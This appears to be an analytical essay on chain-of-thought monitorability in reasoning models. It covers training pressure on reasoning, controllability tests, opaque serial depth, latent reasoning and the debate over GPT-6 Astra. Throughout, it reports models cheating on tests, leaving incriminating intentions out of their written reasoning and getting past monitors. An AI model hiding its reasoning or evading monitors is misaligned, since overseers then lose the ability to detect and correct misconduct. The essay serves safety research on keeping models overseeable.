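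OpenAI's view has become more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can alter their written reasoning on request. Better base models were better at reasoning without writing, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could make models better at altering their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but take them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, which came from testing monitors directly on the models of that time.

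Developers can make a model somewhat easier to monitor without changing any reward. In Guan and colleagues' tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped. But more text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which an OpenAI model missed 19% of another OpenAI model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or an explanation.

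### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

The choice so far has been between scoring reasoning for its content and not scoring it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in December, propose scoring it for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $A$ for a given prompt $x$:

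$$I(Z;A\mid x)=H(A\mid x)-H(A\mid x,Z).$$

Suppose a coding model cheats on 20% of its attempts at a task, and let $A$ be whether it cheats on a given attempt. Before reading the reasoning, a monitor has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about $A$. If the reasoning always reveals whether the model will cheat, it removes all 0.72 bits. If the reasoning looks honest before half of the cheating attempts, it removes only 0.27 bits. Rewarding mutual information between the reasoning and $A$ would favour reasoning that reveals the cheating, whereas penalising mentions of cheating would favour reasoning that hides it.

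The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't train against the monitor later used to check it. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. In models without these problems, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the models' final answers depended more on their reasoning.

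An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), showed why this can't be a complete solution. Monitoring requires some mutual information between the reasoning and the output, but that isn't sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information.

Another limit is that when two methods produce the same output, information about the output doesn't reveal which one the model used. In the pens problem, the sound and flawed traces both let a reader predict "49" with certainty, and so would a trace written around a copied answer. The objective should help most where misconduct affects the output, as when a program detects its tests and returns stored answers. Using the objective also breaks the rule of leaving reasoning alone, but the results suggest that this rule is too broad, at least for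 a reward that doesn't favour reasoning for looking good.

### What laboratories do

Guan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid strong direct optimisation pressure on chains of thought. OpenAI also promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. In September 2026 it said that its automated graders do not receive the chain of thought.

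Earlier that year, OpenAI had used a new scanning system to discover that graders had been given the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found that including the reasoning made no measurable difference to the scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages.

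Redwood's reviewer accepts that a large effect is unlikely but describes a small one that these checks would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalized it only then. The penalty would apply to 0.0015% of all attempts. In a training run of that size, this might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while its other reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance of some suppression of this kind at about 3%, and thought a plausibly larger problem was spillover from output training or imitation of earlier models' outputs.

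Anthropic has made similar errors. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk assessment. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't separate their thinking sharply from their output, so training on the output also affects the thinking.

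Other exceptions are deliberate. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Guan and colleagues list deliberative alignment as a possible threat to monitorability. This OpenAI method includes one round of selecting examples partly by the content of their reasoning. Outsiders can't easily judge how much any of this matters. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, covering how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitoring detects a problem, and how much the reasoning adds. In its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company published all four.

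### How much pressure is too much

Redwood's review reduces part of the dispute to how much training on reasoning it takes to make a model leave something out. A developer could measure this by training the same model repeatedly, varying only the kind of score and the share of attempts scored, from one in 100,000 to all of them. Some runs would reward valid steps, some would penalise objectionable thoughts, and others would use Bakker and Anwar's objective. Runs with either a plain answer check or a reward model that favours pleasing answers would show how much of any change came from spillover.

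The tasks would need to allow misconduct that researchers can identify from actions alone, so that a model couldn't appear to improve just by writing differently. Some of the misconduct should be too complicated to carry out without written reasoning, and some simple enough to need none. Researchers would measure how often each model misbehaved and how often monitors that played no part in training could predict the misconduct from the reasoning. They would also need to track a rare, harmless habit of thought, because the suppression that worries Redwood might not show up in an average.

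If step rewards reduced misconduct and the monitors still caught what remained, developers would have little reason to leave reasoning unscored. If misconduct stayed the same but the monitors caught less of it, Baker's result would extend to labels on correct steps, and developers would have to choose between teaching a model how to reason and being able to see how it reasons. If misconduct and detection both fell sharply, the result would be the hardest to act on, because developers would have a better-behaved model but less chance of noticing when it misbehaved.

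## How far people can steer written and hidden reasoning

Labels, rewards and latent objectives all change a model's weights. Most people who want a model to reason differently can't retrain it, so they have to work with the finished model. Its steerability is how reliably they can change its reasoning as they intend. They can try to steer written reasoning through the prompt or by editing a step, and hidden reasoning by shifting a hidden state in a chosen direction or, in a looped model, by changing the number of loops.

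### Levers on a finished model

Prompting is the oldest of these methods. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked solutions before each question, and large models then wrote out steps too. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly. Models trained by reinforcement learning write steps without being shown how. DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made one such model, R1, less accurate, and advises users to describe the problem and the output they want without giving examples.

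A person can also write part of the reasoning and let the model continue. For example, someone could start the pens problem with "each school gets half of every box, so 17 × 3 = 51", and a model that followed the hint would only have to subtract half the broken pens.

To steer a hidden state, researchers usually need examples of the behaviour they want. A common recipe takes the average hidden state $\bar h_A$ over runs that show behaviour A and the average $\bar h_B$ over runs that show behaviour B. It then adds the difference to the hidden state $h$ in a new run:

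$$v=\bar h_A-\bar h_B,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If $\alpha$ is too small nothing changes, and if it is too large the text tends to break down.

| Lever | Experiment | Effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K | Problems solved rose from about 18% to about 57% | Smaller models often did worse |
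| Altering a written step | Jia and Mu, Gemma 2 9B | The answer went wrong after 3.9% of edits on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard | The model silently ignored most edits on GSM8K |
| Inserting a better model's tokens | Zhang, Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME | Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4% | Responses nearly doubled in length |
| Steering vector | Esakkiraja and colleagues, decisions to use a tool | 7% to 79% of decisions reversed | The written reasoning often justified the new choice |
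| More loops | Huginn on science questions, 4 to 32 passes | Accuracy rose from 23% to 38% | Eight times as many passes through the core |

The effects aren't measured on the same scale because some rows count right answers and others count changed behaviour. Jia and Mu's edits were all errors, so their results don't show how often a model would accept a valid step it wouldn't have written itself. The token insertions worked better, but a trained model had to choose the tokens.

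A written edit can be specific: a person who wants the model to use the number 102 writes "102", and anyone can see what changed. A steering vector is built from examples a person chooses, and it captures whatever those examples have in common, including things nobody noticed. Swapping latent steps between two problems comes closer to a specific edit, but the replacement has to come from a problem the model has already worked through.

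Changing the number of loops gives a person even less control over content, because it changes how much computation a token receives but not which method the model uses. More loops don't always help. Huginn's score on GSM8K without written steps stopped rising after 32 loops.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Until recently, models mostly failed to follow users' instructions about how to write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. Chain-of-thought controllability is the share of reasoning traces that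 complied with the instruction.

Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the scores. In two families of open-weight models, larger models scored somewhat higher, though the effect tapered off. Telling a model that a monitor would read its reasoning raised scores slightly. OpenAI also used an automatic optimiser to search for prompts that improved compliance. These prompts worked on the instructions used in the search but transferred poorly to new ones, such as an instruction to leave out the spaces between words.

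Scores fell as models reasoned for longer. They also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on mathematics.

By September the scores were much higher. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. These figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

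| Model | Traces that complied | Implied compliance per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 99.0% |

The last column is a rough calculation, not an OpenAI result. It assumes that a trace has 50 sentences and that the model complies in each one independently with probability $q$, so the score is $q^{50}$. On that assumption, slips became about eight times rarer as the score rose from 1.7% to 60.9%. A modest improvement in each sentence can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

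By the same calculation, control would fail over long chains. If a trace were 20 times as long, Astra would comply $0.609^{20}$ of the time, or about 0.005%. Real slips won't be independent, but tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that control is harder to maintain over long chains. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but still had difficulty doing so consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

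### Why a high score cuts both ways

Most of the instructions in OpenAI's test concern the surface of the text, so the score doesn't measure whether people can make a model adopt a method. A model can write "17 × 6 = 102" in lowercase sentences without changing how it multiplies. For someone who wants to guide a model, 60.9% is still better than 1.7%.

Banning words is more revealing, because a model can comply without changing its method. Suppose a user tells a model to solve the pens problem without writing 102. The model could write "a hundred and two", use a method that never needs the number, or do the multiplication in its hidden states and continue from 98. All three comply, but in the last case the model uses the same method as before and the reader can no longer see one of the steps.

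That makes a clean trace weaker evidence. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 20% of its attempts, and honest attempts never mention cheating. If the agent leaves its intention out of the text in 10% of the cheating attempts, a trace with no sign of cheating still comes from a cheat with probability

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%.$$

If it leaves the intention out in 60% of them, the probability is about 13%. The reader sees the same clean text in both cases but should trust it less in the second.

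A controllability score can't supply the 60% in that example, because a model that omits something on request may not omit it unasked. OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that naturally pursue misaligned goals, and calls its own version a practical proxy. AISI's finding has the same limit, since it comes from models given explicit instructions and doesn't measure how often they omit things in ordinary use. The link between control and evasion is also inconsistent. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that models with more control were no better at getting past monitors in some OpenAI tests, while thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better than Astra at getting past monitors in some tests.

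OpenAI treats controllability as an early warning. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Even when the score is low, the reasoning may be uninformative, because training that penalises certain thoughts could still remove them from the text.

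### How much happens between two written tokens

A person who steers through text can intervene only at written tokens, not in the model's computation between them. Korbak and colleagues estimated the length of that computation by counting layers, but model designs vary so much that it can be unclear what counts as a layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the count of layers with a measure from complexity theory. They break the whole computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, then mark the points where a person can read what the model has produced. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between readable points:

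$$\text{depth}=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\in C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and $P$ is a path through it that crosses no readable point. The size limit excludes a giant lookup table, which could store every answer and need very little depth. The minimum keeps a wasteful program from counting as deeper than an efficient one that does the same thing.

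Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. To add four numbers, a circuit adds two pairs at once and then adds the results, which takes two rounds. Adding 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds. In a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 operations, for a depth of 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a circuit depth of at most 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Someone might still find a shallower circuit for either model. Each doubling of the length of text the model reads adds only 20 to the larger model's figure.

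Changes to a model's design can matter far more. In a network that passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the longest chain of unread computation can grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A model like Coconut feeds the output of its top layer back into the bottom layer, so if nobody can read the vectors, each latent step adds another pass through the network to that chain. If a model stores opaque memories for later use, the chain can grow without a fixed limit.

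These figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user but suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can use a given point in the computation to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimised that point for, because text that a model learned to write by imitating people should keep roughly the meanings people give it.

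In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research (2026) turn the second idea into a fixed rule. A point counts as readable if it outputs text, code or similar data that the model first learned to imitate in pretraining, and if developers have not added new symbols, made the model treat its tokens as some other kind of data, or run gradients back through the point. They call the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

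The rule lets a developer calculate a model's depth before training it. But ordinary later training can't change the result, so the tokens in a model's chain of thought would still count as readable even if reinforcement learning turned them into gibberish.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for an ordinary Transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\big),$$

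where $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the hidden state and $T$ the number of tokens in the context. With $D=4{,}096$ and $T=131{,}072$, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, so a 60-layer model has a depth of about 4,920.

Suppose the model runs 20 of its 60 layers four times. In a simplified count, it makes 40 + 20 × 4 = 120 layer passes between tokens, and its depth doubles to about 9,840. For a calculation that needs 1,200 dependent layer updates, the ordinary model would have to write at least 19 tokens before answering, but the looped model would have to write at least 9. A person would therefore have about half as many places to read, label or edit the work.

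An ordinary model with 120 layers would have the same depth, so looping is not a separate category on this measure. Still, Redwood Research points out that doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace. It found no open model with a depth above 17,000 among those that reason in text, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. A 60-layer model that took 1,000 latent steps in a row would reach about 4.9 million. Redwood therefore considers long latent reasoning much more worrying than a few loops.

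Depth measures how long a chain of operations a design allows, not how much of that chain a trained model uses. Most of the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied had settled most tokens after one pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of long sequences of very small operations, which Redwood regards as a flaw in its own definition of depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

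### What models can do without writing

A more direct test is to make a model answer without writing any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can solve. AISI did this with mathematics problems and estimated their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes.

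A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks to estimate the length of task that Astra completes half the time. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. The researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

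Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as looking up one item to find out which item to look up next. Extra parallel work can't replace those dependent steps, so we would expect this pattern if Astra could carry out longer chains between tokens. But better training could also teach a model to fit more steps into the same layers, so the pattern doesn't prove that Astra has a deeper design.

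OpenAI's November 2026 study, by Pachocki and colleagues, found evidence for both routes. Models whose base versions had lower perplexity reasoned better without writing, and some architectural changes helped too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

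For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the perplexity is about 1.25, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Better prediction should plausibly bring more hidden reasoning, because people often leave out their working. A web page may give the numbers of boxes and broken pens and then state that each school got 49. To predict "49", a model has to do the arithmetic before writing it, and training rewards the model for learning how. So even a developer who neither uses nor wants a latent objective could produce a model that reasons silently.

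draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for this link and argues that every frontier laboratory should publish how its base models' perplexity relates to what they can do without writing. The evidence is a correlation. Models with lower perplexity are usually also larger and newer, and the correlation alone can't separate the effects.

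The November study found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more controllable, which need not conflict with the sharp fall in controllability that OpenAI reported in March. The OLMo run trained only on mathematics, which did not reward the model for following instructions about its wording, whereas a frontier model trains on a much wider mix of tasks. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the effect of reinforcement learning on controllability depends on the training tasks.

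Another case besides Astra is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind acknowledges is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网. AISI reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. AISI still considers monitors useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

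### The dispute over Astra's design

Press reports in September 2026 described Astra as a looped model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes looping as a way to let models think longer before producing each token of their chain of thought. Researchers often call this recurrent depth.

OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, controls its chain of thought better, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed Astra's design. According to the summary of the November study, some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, but the summary doesn't mention loops or how much they contributed to Astra.

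Critics worry mainly that OpenAI relies heavily on reading chains of thought to keep its models under control, while its newest models can do more without writing one. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites OpenAI's own documents for both facts and argues that together they are alarming. Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's controllability tests, wrote that such monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. He also said that OpenAI would investigate the decline and try to reverse it.

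Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts much of this. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release began, he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his admission that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. His position is awkward because he co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, but wanting the industry to preserve readable reasoning is consistent with thinking that such reasoning can't be the only safeguard.

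According to Sify, Raschka thinks that looping is an old technique, that nothing public confirms it caused Astra's lower monitorability, and that the connection is much weaker than some headlines suggested. The looped models with published designs partly support his view. Huginn and Ouro both reason best when they write out their steps, and a model with a few loops is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary model with more layers.

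Redwood Research takes a position between the two. It calls the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it. That seems the fairest reading. The jump from about six minutes to about 40 is large, and its concentration in serial tasks suggests that depth contributed. However, Astra differs from earlier models in many ways, and lower perplexity would shift its results in the same direction.

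The dispute has also become harder for outsiders to judge. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, who had raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to their safety concerns. Understanding AI reports that the researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

### Disclosures that would separate the explanations

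OpenAI could answer the narrowest question by publishing the depths of Astra and Sol, including the largest number of loops that Astra uses in practice. These figures wouldn't reveal how either model works, and Redwood Research argues that companies should share them. If the depths were similar, loops would be a poor explanation for the difference between the models.

If Astra proved much deeper, OpenAI could then compare it with the general trend by plotting each base model's perplexity against the longest problems it solves without writing out its reasoning, and marking which models use loops. Astra's gains would owe little to looping if it lay close to the line through the models without loops. The looped design would be a more likely cause if Astra lay far above that line, though later training could still have contributed.

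Comparing two models trained on the same data to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, would give the clearest evidence. Running Astra with fewer loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret, because a model that always made four passes in training may fail with one pass for reasons unrelated to reasoning. OpenAI would need to report both models' results on serial and parallel tasks separately, along with their controllability at several lengths of reasoning.

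According to The Next Web, developers report monitorability to the EU's AI Office under the European Union's code of practice, so the regulator may see some of this information before the public does. Whether loops or better prediction caused most of the decline matters for other models too. If loops did, developers could keep reasoning readable by limiting the number of loops. If better prediction did, each improved base model would rely less on written steps, and limiting loops would only slow the loss.
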